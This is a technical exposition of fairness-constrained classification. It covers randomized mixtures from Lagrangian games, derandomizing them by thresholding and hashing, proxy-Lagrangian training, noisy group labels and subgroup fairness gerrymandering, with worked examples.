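The exponentiated-gradient reduction returns a mixture of classifiers because, without convexity, there may be no single classifier that forms a saddle point with the multipliers. *Two-Player Games for Efficient Non-Convex Constrained Optimization* (Cotter, Jiang and Sridharan, 2018) gives an example. A model's two parameters can take any values in a rectangle, and three linear constraints restrict them to a triangle inside it. The loss is strictly concave (dome-shaped) and remains so when linear penalties are added, so the model player's best response is always a corner of the rectangle, whatever the multipliers are. All four corners lie outside the triangle, so the multiplier player can always gain by raising a multiplier, and no choice of parameters and multipliers is a saddle point.

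The cosine problem from the first section has the same defect. At λ = 1, either end of the interval is a best response for the model player, but the multiplier player gains by lowering λ if the model player picks x = 0, and by raising it if the model player picks x = π/2. Choosing between the two ends with a fair coin toss fixes this, because the constraint then holds exactly on average and changing λ doesn't affect the payoff. Game theorists call this a mixed equilibrium, and one exists under general conditions even when no single-model equilibrium does.

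Cotter and colleagues may have seen the same problem in real training. When they trained a small neural network on the COMPAS data, its error and constraint violations oscillated. This is weaker evidence than the geometric example, because the multiplier updates alone can cause oscillation, as they did in the cosine problem until Ramirez and colleagues damped them.

### When a coin toss lowers the error

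Randomization can also make a fair classifier more accurate than any deterministic one. Agarwal and Deshpande (2022), in *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation*, show this with a small example, which translates into eight loan applicants. (This is Sushant Agarwal, not the Agarwal of the reduction.)

| | Group a, type 1 | Group b, type 1 | Group b, type 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
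| Applicants | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Would repay | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The lender sees only the group and the type, and must approve both groups at exactly the same rate. A deterministic rule makes the same decision for identical applicants, so it approves all of group a or none of it. In group b it can approve 0%, 50% or 100%. The rates match only if the lender approves everyone or refuses everyone. Four of the eight applicants would repay, so either rule is wrong for half of them.

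The lender can instead toss a coin for each member of group a, while approving type 1 and refusing type 2 in group b. Both approval rates are then 50%. Each decision in group a is wrong with probability ½, so group a has two expected errors and group b has one, which gives an error rate of 3/8. Without the fairness constraint the error rate would be 2/8, so parity lowers accuracy by 1/8, half as much as it does without the coin toss.

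Agarwal and Deshpande prove that the best classifier under demographic parity always has a similar form, provided the lender knows the true distribution and may use group membership. It ranks the applicants in each group by their probability of repayment and approves the same top share of each group. It randomizes only where the cut-off falls inside a block of applicants with equal probabilities, which happens for at most one block per group. *Optimal Binary Classification Beyond Accuracy* (2021) reports a similar result for a broad class of performance measures, where a deterministic cut-off can do worse than the best randomized one when many cases share exactly the same probability. With finely graded features such blocks are small, so randomizing should help little. The reduction's mixture randomizes more often, because it leaves the decision to chance for every applicant on whom its classifiers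 disagree.

### Shrinking the mixture to m + 1 models

A mixture of every model from a training run can contain hundreds or thousands of them. Cotter and colleagues showed how to reduce it to at most m + 1 models when there are m constraints. They save T models during training and measure the loss g₀ and each constraint gᵢ for every one of them. They then look for the best probabilities p:

$$\min_{p}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, g_0(\theta_t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t\, g_i(\theta_t) \le \varepsilon \;\text{ for each } i, \qquad p_t \ge 0, \quad \sum_t p_t = 1.$$

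The measured values are now fixed numbers, so this is a linear program, which always has an optimal solution at a corner of its feasible region. With T unknowns, a corner is a point where T of the conditions hold with equality. One of these is the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1, and the constraints supply at most m more. The rest must be conditions of the form p_t ≥ 0, so at least T − m − 1 of the probabilities are zero.

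Suppose the only constraint is that group a's approval rate may exceed the overall rate by at most 5 points. Three saved models have error rates of 10%, 12% and 15%, and excesses of 9, 4 and 1 points. An equal mixture has an error rate of 12.3% and an excess of 4.7 points. The linear program instead uses the first model 20% of the time and the second 80%, which lowers the error rate to 11.6% and brings the excess to exactly 5 points. The mixture meets the limit even though the first model alone would exceed it by 4 points.

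On the training data, the linear program can't do worse than the equal mixture, because the equal mixture is one of its candidates. In a test on the Adult data with four equal-opportunity constraints, the procedure cut 100 saved models to 3, and the test error fell from 16.3% to 15.5%. In another test on recognizing handwritten digits under four kinds of image corruption, it put all the probability on a single model. Cotter and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to removing poor models from early in training.

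### Objections to decisions by chance

Even a mixture of three models can give the same person different answers on different days. An applicant who asks why a lender refused her may be told that another random draw would have approved her. An auditor cannot reproduce the decision without a record of which model made it. Mixtures also take more memory and are harder to test and debug.

*On Making Stochastic Classifiers Deterministic* (Cotter, Gupta and Narasimhan, 2019) adds that some uses make no sense with a randomized classifier. Its example is a spam filter that rejects a given message 99% of the time. A spammer who sends 100 copies has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and a 95% chance with 300.

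Random decisions also conflict with another idea of fairness, that similar individuals should receive similar outcomes. Demographic parity and equalized odds concern averages over groups, so a classifier can satisfy them perfectly while treating two identical people differently. Cotter and colleagues don't consider this objection decisive. They point out that people often accept a lottery as fair if they trust how it works, whatever their own result. They also credit Nathan Srebro, a co-author of the equalized-odds paper, with the remark that replacing a random choice with an arbitrary one isn't necessarily an improvement. In the example of the eight applicants, the lender can't see any relevant difference between the four people in group a, so a fixed rule that approved two of them would have to rely on something irrelevant, such as their names, while a lottery would at least give each of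 them the same chance.

A random decision is harder to justify when the applicants do differ and the lender randomizes only because the optimizer produced several models. That lender has good reason to look for a deterministic classifier instead.

### Using one model from the training run

The simplest substitute is the last iterate, the model at the final training step. Cotter and colleagues compared it with three alternatives on seven data sets: the equal mixture, the shrunk mixture and the "best" iterate. They chose the best iterate by ranking the saved models once by training error and once by worst constraint violation, then taking the model whose worse rank was closest to the top. No other saved model does better on both measures.

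The last iterate was unreliable. It did worse than the best iterate on the test data for four of the seven data sets and performed similarly on the other three. In one COMPAS run, the last iterate had a higher test error than an unconstrained model (32.3% against 31.1%) and a larger violation on the training data. In a run on bank marketing data, it predicted the more common class for everybody. Language model researchers have since designed optimizers whose last iterate provably converges, but the fairness experiments used ordinary updates, which lack that guarantee.

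The best iterate did well enough that Cotter and colleagues recommend practitioners use either it or the shrunk mixture. With their preferred optimizer, it was never worse than the shrunk mixture on both error and constraint violation at once. That is a lenient standard, because a model with a low error can meet it despite a large violation. Their hardest problem required at least 95% recall in each of 16 countries, along with three other constraints. On that problem, the best iterate had a lower test error than the mixture (17% against 20%) but missed its worst constraint by 17 points, compared with 9 for the mixture. On the training data, the mixture met every constraint, while the best iterate missed one by 7 points.

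A single model also did poorly in the 2019 experiments, which imposed 20 or more constraints at once. In the first experiment, the mixture had much smaller violations than the best iterate. A good single model is plausibly harder to find with more constraints, though the two sets of experiments also differ in other ways. The grid search from the previous section also avoids mixtures, but only for problems with very few constraints.

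### Thresholding

The other remedies keep the mixture and replace the random draw. For applicant x, let f(x) be the probability that the mixture approves. Thresholding approves x whenever f(x) is above ½, which is a weighted majority vote of the models. With two models, it always uses the more probable one, so the 20–80 mixture above becomes its second model.

Cotter and colleagues prove that thresholding changes any error rate or approval rate by at most the average of

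$$\min\{f(x),\, 1-f(x)\}$$

over the people the rate covers. If the mixture is nearly certain about everybody, thresholding is almost harmless. If it is not, the damage can be as large as the bound permits. When f(x) is 0.51 for every applicant, the original classifier refuses 49% of them and the thresholded one refuses nobody. For the eight applicants in the earlier example, f(x) is exactly ½ throughout group a, so thresholding refuses the whole group while still approving half of group b. This removes the parity that the coin toss achieved.

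### Hashing the inputs

A hash function turns an applicant's features into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same features. Cotter and colleagues scale this number to lie between 0 and 1 and use it as the applicant's threshold. The lender refuses an applicant with f(x) = 0.3 and a hash value of 0.62, and will refuse her every time she applies with the same details. Among many applicants with f(x) = 0.3, about 30% have hash values below 0.3, so the lender approves about the same share as before.

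This cannot work if too many people are identical. Cotter and colleagues prove that for any randomized classifier f, there is some rate that every deterministic classifier gets wrong by at least

$$\max_{x}\; P[X = x]\,\cdot\,\min\{f(x),\, 1-f(x)\}.$$

The first factor is the share of people with features x, and the second measures how uncertain the decision is for them. In group a of the eight applicants, the share is 1 and the uncertainty is ½, so the bound is ½. A deterministic rule can approve only 0% or 100% of this group, so it misses the 50% target by 50 percentage points, which matches the bound.

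Hashing comes with an upper bound that depends on the same two quantities. It requires a hash function chosen at random from a pairwise-independent family, in which the values for any two different inputs are statistically independent. Wu, Chen and Liu (2022), in *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, state a simplified version. If the hash function has k possible values, the average approval rate over all choices of hash function is off by at most 1/k, and the variance of the approval rate satisfies

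$$\text{variance} \;\le\; \max_{b}\, P[x \text{ is in bucket } b]\;\cdot\;\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)(1-f(x))\big] \;+\; \frac{1}{k}.$$

A bucket is a set of inputs that the program hashes together. With exact hashing, every distinct input has its own bucket.

If 10,000 applicants all differ in some detail and all have f(x) = ½, the largest bucket holds 1/10,000 of them, and f(1 − f) is ¼. If k is very large, the standard deviation of the approval rate is at most 0.5 percentage points. For a minority of 100 applicants, it is at most 5 points. Tossing a separate coin for each applicant would produce the same spread, so hashing makes the group rates no less reliable than the lottery it replaces. Unlike a lottery, the hash function fixes one outcome, so a minority whose approval rate comes out 5 points low stays there until the applicants or the function change.

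The condition that no single input is too common also matters outside fairness. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) converts randomized hypotheses into deterministic ones with the same error guarantee. Its proof covers inputs from a Gaussian or similar continuous distribution, and long random strings of binary features.

Cotter and colleagues also developed a method called variable binning for mixtures of a few models. It groups similar applicants into clusters and divides each cluster among the models in proportion to their probabilities in the mixture. With the 20–80 mixture, about a fifth of each cluster goes to the first model and the rest to the second. Its bound is similar to the one for hashing but has no terms in k.

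### The 2019 experiments

The experiments used linear models on six data sets, including Adult, COMPAS and the law school data. In the first task, the model's true positive rate for a protected group had to stay within 0.01 of the overall rate at each of four false positive rates, which required 24 constraints. The optimizer returned mixtures of only three to five models. Cotter and colleagues then measured how far each deterministic version differed from the mixture it replaced.

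Thresholding did poorly on three of the six data sets. On the law school test data, it changed the fairness measure by 0.11, compared with 0.03 for hashing and 0.02 for variable binning. But on COMPAS, it reproduced the fairness measure more closely than the other two methods. The result depends on how often the models in the mixture disagree, which varies by data set.

The second task was regression. The model's predictions for the protected group had to have nearly the same distribution as its predictions for everyone, with a tolerance of 0.01 in each of ten ranges. Averaging the models' outputs, the counterpart of thresholding here, failed on four data sets. Hashing and variable binning both kept the prediction error close to the mixture's, and Cotter and colleagues call the two methods' results comparable on most data sets. Their effects on fairness varied more. On a data set of Wikipedia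 comments, variable binning changed the fairness measure by 0.18 on the test data, while hashing changed it by 0.01. On other data sets, even hashing changed the measure by up to 0.07, several times the tolerance. A developer who makes a mixture deterministic should therefore check afterwards whether the constraints still hold.

### Why hashing treats similar people differently

A good hash function scatters similar inputs, so two applicants whose incomes differ by one dollar get unrelated thresholds. A spammer can again use the trick of retrying, this time by adding a space to the message to change its hash value. Cotter and colleagues describe classifiers as more or less "orderly". Thresholding is the most orderly method, a fresh draw for each decision is the least, and hashing lies in between.

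They suggest clustering similar applicants and giving each cluster one hash value, but their bound gets worse as the clusters get larger and fewer. They present this as a trade-off between orderliness and accurate group rates. A reviewer for NeurIPS (2019), the conference that published the paper, doubted that the experiments show that group fairness requires disorder. The doubt is reasonable because the bounds cover only the paper's methods, and the lower bound concerns identical inputs, not similar ones.

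Wu and colleagues made the problem precise. They call a classifier metric-fair if

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le \alpha\, d(x, x') + \beta$$

for every pair of people, where d is a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how different the two are. For a deterministic classifier chosen at random from a family, the left-hand side becomes the probability that the two people get different decisions. Wu and colleagues prove that hashing can be almost as unfair by this measure as possible. They place any number of people very close together, with half of them slightly above f(x) = ½ and half slightly below. The original classifier treats them all nearly alike. After hashing, any two of them get different decisions about half the time, which is what independent coin tosses would give.

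An even simpler method preserves metric fairness completely. The lender draws one threshold at random and applies it to everyone. Applicants with approval probabilities of 0.50 and 0.51 get different decisions only if the threshold falls between the two, which has a 1% chance. But all the decisions depend on a single draw, so if everyone has f(x) = ½, the lender approves either everyone or no one.

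Wu and colleagues' own method uses locality-sensitive hashing. The probability that two inputs land in different buckets equals the distance between them. A second, pairwise-independent hash function then assigns a threshold to each bucket. Close neighbors usually share a threshold, while the overall approval rate still averages over many buckets. The table compares the methods for 10,000 distinct applicants who all have f(x) = ½, assuming the locality-sensitive hash spreads them evenly over 100 buckets.

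| Method | Share approved | Chance that two applicants at distance 0.02 get different decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw for each decision | 50%, give or take 0.5 points | 50% |
| Thresholding at ½ | 0% | 0% |
| Hashing each applicant | 50%, give or take 0.5 points | 50% |
| One random threshold | 0% or 100% | 0% |
| Locality-sensitive hashing | 50%, give or take 5 points | 1% |

In general, the method raises α by at most ½ and β by a small amount that shrinks as k grows. These limits apply to the average over all choices of hash function, but the lender has to use a single one, for which the guarantee is looser. For example, with k = 500 and an original classifier that has α = 1 and β = 0, there is at least a 75% chance that 76% or more of the pairs within distance 0.05 get identical decisions.

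Someone also has to choose the distance, and that choice is a judgment about fairness because it determines who counts as similar. Locality-sensitive hash functions exist for many standard distances, but not for every measure of similarity a lender might want. Wu and colleagues leave open whether a distance can be designed so that the method also preserves fairness with respect to a protected attribute. A small group whose members resemble one another could end up in a few large buckets, and its approval rate would then vary widely.

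No deterministic method can entirely prevent similar people from getting different decisions. A rule that approves some people and refuses others has a boundary, and people just on either side of it get different decisions, as happens with ordinary credit-score cut-offs.

### Fair classifiers that are nearly deterministic

More recent work tries to avoid the conversion by finding classifiers that use little randomness. *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) derives the most accurate fair classifier for any number of classes. This classifier gives each class i a score β_i(x), the class's probability adjusted by the fairness multipliers, and chooses the class with the highest score. As in Agarwal and Deshpande's result, it uses randomness only to break ties.

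Zhang and colleagues give two ways to get a deterministic classifier. The first applies when they enforce fairness during training, using a method similar to the reduction. They fix the multipliers at their average over the run and train one more model against them. They accept that this may reduce accuracy somewhat or violate the constraints mildly. Without convexity, it can fail. In the cosine problem, a model trained against the equilibrium multiplier ends up at one end of the interval or the other, and neither end is the solution.

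The second route adjusts the outputs of a model that is already trained. To make the calculation smoother, Zhang and colleagues reward a little randomness and obtain

$$h_i(x) = \frac{e^{\beta_i(x)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_j(x)/\tau}},$$

where h_i(x) is the probability of choosing class i and τ controls the amount of randomness. With two classes and τ = 0.01, a lead of 0.1 in the score makes the choice more than 99.99% certain, while a lead of 0.01 makes it 73% certain. Zhang and colleagues recommend a small τ and describe the resulting classifier as "already nearly deterministic". Their error bounds set a limit on how small it should be, because the effect of sampling error grows in proportion to 1/τ.

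Always taking the most probable class removes the remaining randomness. This changes the group rates very little when few people are near a tie, but it would fail for the eight loan applicants because everyone in group a is exactly at a tie.

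## Proxy losses, uncertain group labels and unlisted subgroups in fairness constraints

The methods so far assume that the program can measure exactly what the lender wants to limit. Often it uses an approximation instead, such as a smooth function of the classifier's scores in place of the approval rate, a guess at each applicant's group in place of the real one, or a list of groups that leaves out some combinations. Training can then satisfy every stated limit while the lender's decisions still break the rule the lender intended.

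### Why gradient training needs a proxy

Most classifiers compute a score f(x) for each applicant and approve those who score above zero. Neural networks learn these scores by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss. The approval rate changes only when somebody's score crosses zero, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and gradient descent can't optimize it directly. For example, if a small parameter change raises an applicant's score from 0.30 to 0.31, the lender approves her either way and the rate stays the same.

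The exponentiated-gradient reduction avoids this by turning the constraint into labels and weights, but it needs a full training run in every round. Solving the exact problem directly is no easier. *Fair and Accurate Regression* (Deza, Gómez and Atamtürk, 2024) studies models that predict a number and limits how far the share of high predictions may differ between a protected group and everyone. It shows that the problem is NP-hard even for a linear model with a single cut-off for high predictions and no prediction error to minimize.

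Researchers therefore replace the count with a function that gradient descent can optimize, called a relaxation. The simplest relaxation uses the score itself, so the constraint limits the difference between the groups' average scores. The table shows how this can fail, using an example with four applicants in each group.

| | Scores in group a | Scores in group b | Gap in average score | Approved in a | Approved in b |
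|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 1, 1, 1, −3 | −1, −1, −1, 3 | 0 | 75% | 25% |
| Add 2 to every score | 3, 3, 3, −1 | 1, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 75% | 100% |
| Add 4 to every score | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 3, 3, 3, 7 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

In the first row, one very low score in group a and one very high score in group b cancel the difference between the two groups' other applicants, so the relaxed gap is zero even though the approval rates differ by 50 points. Adding a constant to every score never changes the relaxed gap, but it can reverse the real gap (second row) or close it by approving everybody (third row). *Spectral Algorithms for Computing Fair Support Vector Machines* (2017) had already pointed out that the decision threshold drops out of this constraint, which leaves a linear condition that is easy to optimize.

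### Relaxations that fail

Lohaus, Perrot and von Luxburg (2020), in *Too Relaxed to Be Fair*, showed that the problem also arises on real data. They trained classifiers on 1,000 people from the Adult census data, varying the allowed gap in average scores and the strength of regularization, which keeps the classifier simple. With weak regularization, reducing the allowed gap in scores had no effect on the real gap in approval rates. In their explanation, a flexible classifier can satisfy the relaxed constraint by greatly changing the scores of a few selected people, as in the first row of the table. It can do this with little loss of accuracy while leaving nearly all the decisions unchanged.

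They then compared two versions of the linear relaxation on six data sets, requiring a gap of exactly zero. On the Dutch census data, both versions did reasonably well with linear classifiers but failed with more flexible ones. On a data set of celebrity photographs, neither kind of classifier came close to parity.

A more careful relaxation is the hinge, which bounds each decision from above and below:

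$$1-\max(0,\,1-f(x)) \;\le\; \mathbf{1}\{f(x)>0\} \;\le\; \max(0,\,1+f(x)).$$

To stop group a's approval rate from exceeding group b's, the program overestimates approvals in group a and underestimates them in group b. Any classifier that meets the relaxed limit then meets the real one. But if the lender wants to limit the gap in both directions, no classifier can meet a relaxed limit of 0.05 on both. For any one person, the upper and lower estimates differ by at least 1, so the two relaxed gaps add up to at least 2, and at least one of them must be 1 or more.

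Wu, Zhang and Wu proposed a method in 2019 that adjusts the relaxed limits to compensate for this. Lohaus and colleagues found that the adjusted problem often still had no solution. On their two-dimensional example, it had none whenever the allowed gap was 1.13 or less in each direction. Approval rates can never differ by more than 1, so the method could not achieve any limit that would have restricted the model. Deza and colleagues describe the opposite failure in their regression problem. The standard relaxation lets each yes-or-no variable take the value ½, and the ordinary regression model, trained without regard to fairness, then satisfies the constraint perfectly.

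Later relaxations follow the count more closely. Padh, Antognini and colleagues (2020), in *Addressing Fairness in Classification with a Model-Agnostic Multi-Objective Algorithm*, replace each decision with

$$\tanh\big(c\,\max(0,\,f(x))\big),$$

which approaches the true count as c grows. For the first row of the table, where the true gap is 0.50, this gives 0.32 at c = 1 and about 0.50 at c = 3. But for an applicant with a score of 1, the gradient falls from 0.42 to 0.03, so the closer approximation gives the optimizer much less to work with. Applicants with negative scores contribute no gradient at any c. On a two-dimensional example like that of Lohaus and colleagues, the new relaxation resembled the true gap much more closely than the older ones did. On public data sets, Padh and colleagues report a smaller loss of accuracy than existing methods had, but their method also includes a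 new optimizer, so the improvement may not come from the relaxation.

Lohaus and colleagues' method, SearchFair, adds a relaxed gap to the loss with a weight λ, trains a classifier, and measures the real gap in approval rates. If the classifier favors one group at λ = 0 and the other at λ = 1, SearchFair tries the midpoint, keeps the half in which the real gap changes sign, and repeats ten times. They prove that the real gap varies continuously with λ when the training problem is strongly convex, so some weight in between must give a gap of zero. Strong convexity rules out the jump in the cosine problem, where no fixed weight reaches the solution. SearchFair handles only one constraint on two groups, and it doesn't guarantee that the fair classifier is accurate. On the Adult dataset, it and every other method that achieved demographic parity gave nearly everyone the same prediction.

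### The proxy-Lagrangian

SearchFair trains the classifier with the relaxation but sets the weight using the real gap. Cotter and colleagues had already built the same division into the Lagrangian game, for any number of constraints. Because only the model player's updates require gradients of the constraints, that player can use a smooth proxy while the multiplier player uses constraint values counted from actual decisions.

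Let g₀ be the loss, gᵢ the true violation of constraint i (the measured rate minus its limit), and g̃ᵢ a smooth proxy that is never smaller than gᵢ. The model player minimizes the first expression below, and the multiplier player maximizes the second:

$$L_{\text{model}} = \lambda_0\, g_0(\theta) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, \tilde{g}_i(\theta), \qquad L_{\text{mult}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \lambda_i\, g_i(\theta).$$

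The weights λ₀, …, λₘ are nonnegative and add up to 1. The multiplier player moves weight from the loss to any constraint the model violates, and moves it back to the loss when the model satisfies every constraint by a margin.

The game is no longer zero-sum. Suppose the true violation is 0.07 and the proxy violation is 0.25. Moving a weight of 0.1 onto this constraint gains the multiplier player 0.007 but adds 0.025 to the model player's penalty. Finding an equilibrium of a general non-zero-sum game is computationally hard, even when each player has a finite number of choices, so Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker kind of equilibrium. In it, the model player could not have done noticeably better with any single fixed model, and the multiplier player could not have done noticeably better by consistently swapping one choice for another.

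The result is again a mixture of the models from all rounds, but each model's probability is proportional to λ₀ in its round. Models that broke a constraint tend to have a low λ₀ and so count for little. If the players' remaining gains are at most ε_θ and ε_λ, and λ̄₀ is the average of λ₀, the mixture satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[g_i] \le \frac{\varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar{\lambda}_0}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[g_0] \le \min_{\theta:\, \tilde{g}(\theta) \le 0} g_0(\theta) + \frac{\varepsilon_\theta + \varepsilon_\lambda}{\bar{\lambda}_0}.$$

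The first guarantee concerns the true constraints. The second is weaker than it looks, because it compares the mixture only with models that satisfy the proxy constraints. The method's guaranteed accuracy is therefore no better than that of a method that relaxes the constraints for both players, though it has more room to find a better model. Both guarantees need λ̄₀ to stay well above zero, which the theory ensures only if some model meets every proxy constraint with a margin. With hinge proxies and a tight limit in both directions, no such model exists, so the theory provides neither guarantee.

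### Why the multiplier player needs swap regret

In the exponentiated-gradient reduction, the multiplier player only had to avoid external regret, which is regret against the best fixed multipliers. That isn't enough here, because the final mixture gives some rounds more weight than others. An example with two constraints and two rounds shows the problem.

| Round | Multiplier player's full weight on | Violation of first constraint | Violation of second constraint |
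|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The loss | +10 points | 0 |
| 2 | Second constraint | −10 points | +10 points |

The multiplier player earns 0 in the first round and 10 in the second, an average of 5. Always choosing the loss or always choosing the first constraint would have averaged 0, and always choosing the second constraint would have averaged 5, so the external regret is zero. But λ₀ is 1 in the first round and 0 in the second, so the final mixture consists entirely of the first model, which violates the first constraint by 10 points.

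Swap regret detects this. It compares the player's choices with rules such as "whenever you put weight on the loss, put it on the first constraint instead". That rule would have gained 10 points in the first round, or an average of 5 per round. In general, the average gain from such a swap is the average of λ₀ × gᵢ over the rounds. If no swap gains more than ε_λ, dividing by λ̄₀ gives the first guarantee above. With only one constraint, low external regret already implies the same bound.

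The stronger requirement makes the algorithm converge more slowly. The multiplier player maintains a table of (m + 1) × (m + 1) numbers, and the number of rounds needed for a given ε_λ grows in proportion to (m + 1) log(m + 1), whereas it grows only logarithmically in the exponentiated-gradient reduction. If no violation exceeds 1, four constraints need about 13,000 rounds to reach ε_λ = 0.05, and 100 constraints need about 750,000. However, each round takes much less computation than in the reduction, since it can be a single gradient step.

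### What the experiments found

The Adult test from the previous section required a linear model to identify high earners in each of four groups at no less than 95% of the overall rate. Without constraints, the model had a test error of 14.2%, and its rate for Black people was 82% of the overall rate. Using a hinge relaxation of the constraints for both players raised the rate for Black people to 111% of the overall rate and the error to 15.5%. With the proxy-Lagrangian, the rate for Black people was 94.9% of the overall rate and the error stayed at 14.2%. Both results are for the shrunken mixtures. The proxy-Lagrangian missed the target only on the test data, which Cotter and colleagues attribute to the lack of the accidental safety margin that the hinge had provided.

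Cotter and colleagues' larger study had less clear-cut results. It compared three optimizers on seven data sets: the hinge for both players, the proxy-Lagrangian with swap regret, and a simpler version with external regret, which has no guarantee. The table gives each shrunken mixture's test error, then its worst test violation in percentage points. A negative violation means that the model was strictly within every limit.

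| Task | Hinge for both players | True rates, swap regret | True rates, external regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 9.5%, −0.3 | 9.5%, 0.2 | 9.5%, −0.2 |
| Adult | 14.4%, 0.3 | 14.3%, 5.6 | 14.3%, 0.6 |
| COMPAS | 36.8%, 2.8 | 31.7%, 1.1 | 31.5%, 1.5 |
| Matching business listings | 25.4%, 2.8 | 19.8%, 9.0 | 20.6%, 7.5 |
| Recognizing map searches | 31.2%, 3.1 | 30.0%, 1.8 | 31.0%, 2.3 |
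| Filtering search results | 33.7%, −0.1 | 32.4%, 1.3 | 32.4%, 0.7 |

On the seventh task, deciding where to cut off a list of search results, all three had an error of about 36%. On COMPAS and map searches, the proxy-Lagrangian had both a lower error and a smaller violation. On business listings and search filtering, it had a lower error but a larger violation. Its least favorable result was on Adult, where the worst violation with swap regret was 5.6 points, the same as with no constraints, and it was barely more accurate than the hinge.

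Cotter and colleagues advise against relaxing the constraints for both players because this generally did worse, and sometimes much worse, though at one point they call the comparison inconclusive. Their evidence is stronger on the training data, where the proxy-Lagrangian usually came closer to solving the problem it was given. They found no consistent benefit from swap regret over external regret, and they recommend either. External regret usually gave slightly smaller violations and slightly higher errors, and swap regret, the more complicated method, was clearly better only on the map searches.

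Lohaus and colleagues provide some independent support. They compared SearchFair with five alternatives, one of which was a constant classifier. Among the trained alternatives, only the method of Cotter and colleagues reliably matched SearchFair's fairness. Both methods check actual decisions during training, so they need a true rate that the program can compute. Constrained RLHF often lacks such a rate because its cost model is itself a proxy for harm.

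### Errors in the group labels

Counting actual decisions doesn't help if the program assigns people to the wrong groups. *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) lists several ways this can happen. Survey respondents may hide their religion or sexual orientation for fear of discrimination. Census data may be ten years old. Many image collections have no group labels, so developers use another classifier to guess them. A lender might use zip codes as a rough sign of social class.

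Wang and colleagues bound how far the true groups can miss their limits when the program enforces its constraints on the recorded groups and ignores the labeling errors. For each group j, let γ_j be an upper bound on the total variation distance between the distributions of features and outcomes in the true group and the recorded group. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the recorded group meets its limit, the true group misses that limit by at most γ_j. When the two groups are the same size, γ_j can be the share of the true group's members who have the wrong label.

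A worst case shows that the bound is tight. Group a has 1,000 members, and the records list 1,000 people in it, but 100 of those (10%) are outsiders and 100 real members are missing. The lender approves 50% of all applicants and 500 of the people recorded in group a, so the recorded rates match. If the 500 include all 100 outsiders and the lender refuses all 100 missing members, it has approved only 400 of the 1,000 real members, or 40%, which is 10 points below the overall rate.

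Labeling errors usually do less damage than this. According to Wang and colleagues, Lamy and colleagues showed that with only two groups, tightening the allowed gap is enough. Suppose group b has 9,000 members and the labeling errors are unrelated to anything else about the applicants. The recorded group a is then 90% real members of group a, and the recorded group b is about 1% members of group a. The recorded gap is about 89% of the true one, so a lender who wants a true gap of at most 5 points should set the limit at 4.4. The worst case requires errors that are correlated with the decisions, which can happen when, for example, a zip code influences both the group label and the loan decision.

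Wang and colleagues propose two methods that protect the true groups without assuming that the errors are unrelated to the decisions. The first, distributionally robust optimization, requires the constraint to hold for every distribution within distance γ_j of the recorded group's distribution. In the example, if the true approval rate could be up to 10 points below the recorded rate, the recorded rate must be at least 60% to guarantee a true rate of 50%.

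This approach is safe but can be too strict. If the lender allows a 5-point gap in either direction and 10% of every group has the wrong label, each group's recorded rate would have to be both at least 5 points above the overall rate and at least 5 points below it, which is impossible.

The second method needs more information, in the form of a small additional data set with both true and recorded labels. From this, the program estimates how often members of each recorded group belong to each true group. It then considers every way of assigning people to true groups that fits these estimates, and requires the constraint to hold for the worst one. In the game, an additional opponent chooses the assignments while the multiplier player chooses the weights.

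The extra information helps when errors run in one direction. Suppose the 1,000 people recorded in group a all belong to it, but another 100 members hid their membership. If the lender approves 500 of the 1,000, then in the worst case it refused all 100 hidden members, and the true approval rate is 500 out of 1,100, or 45.5%. The first method uses only the fact that about 9% of the group is missing from the records, so it has to allow for a rate of 40.9%. The recorded groups don't have to resemble the true ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that country of residence could stand in for the language someone speaks at home, as long as the additional data show how the two are related.

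In two case studies, both methods met the limits for the true groups on average, while the naive approach of ignoring labeling errors did not. Both methods still depend on a reliable estimate of the labeling error. A developer who had accurate group labels for a representative sample would need little else to check the result directly.

### Subgroups that nobody listed

A constraint can also fail when every measurement is correct. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply from two racial groups, and the lender approves them at these rates:

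| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group a | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Group b | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A classifier can satisfy demographic parity for race and for sex yet refuse every man in racial group a and every woman in racial group b. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) named this problem after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party. It can happen without intent, because the optimizer only has to equalize refusal rates between races and between sexes, not among the four combinations of race and sex.

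With two attributes, the lender can add the four combinations to the list, as Agarwal and colleagues did in one version of the Adult data. With more attributes, the list soon becomes too long. For each yes-or-no attribute, a subgroup can include only people with a yes, only people with a no, or both, so ten attributes give 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, subgroups, and 30 give about 200 trillion. With ten attributes, the bound on the number of rounds in the exponentiated-gradient reduction would rise only about sevenfold compared with two groups, but the program would have to measure every subgroup in every round.

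Kearns and colleagues instead describe the subgroups by a family S of rules, such as all combinations of attributes or all linear cut-offs on them. For demographic parity, they require

$$P[s(x)=1]\,\cdot\,\big|P[h(x)=1 \mid s(x)=1] - P[h(x)=1]\big| \le \gamma \quad \text{for every } s \in S,$$

where s(x) = 1 means that the person belongs to the subgroup. A similar condition covers false positive rates. The first factor makes the limit looser for smaller subgroups. At γ = 0.01, a subgroup with 10% of the population may differ from the overall rate by 10 points, and a subgroup with 1% may differ by any amount. This keeps the definition testable, since no data set is large enough to measure the approval rate of every tiny subgroup. It also means that the lender could refuse everyone in a small enough minority and still pass.

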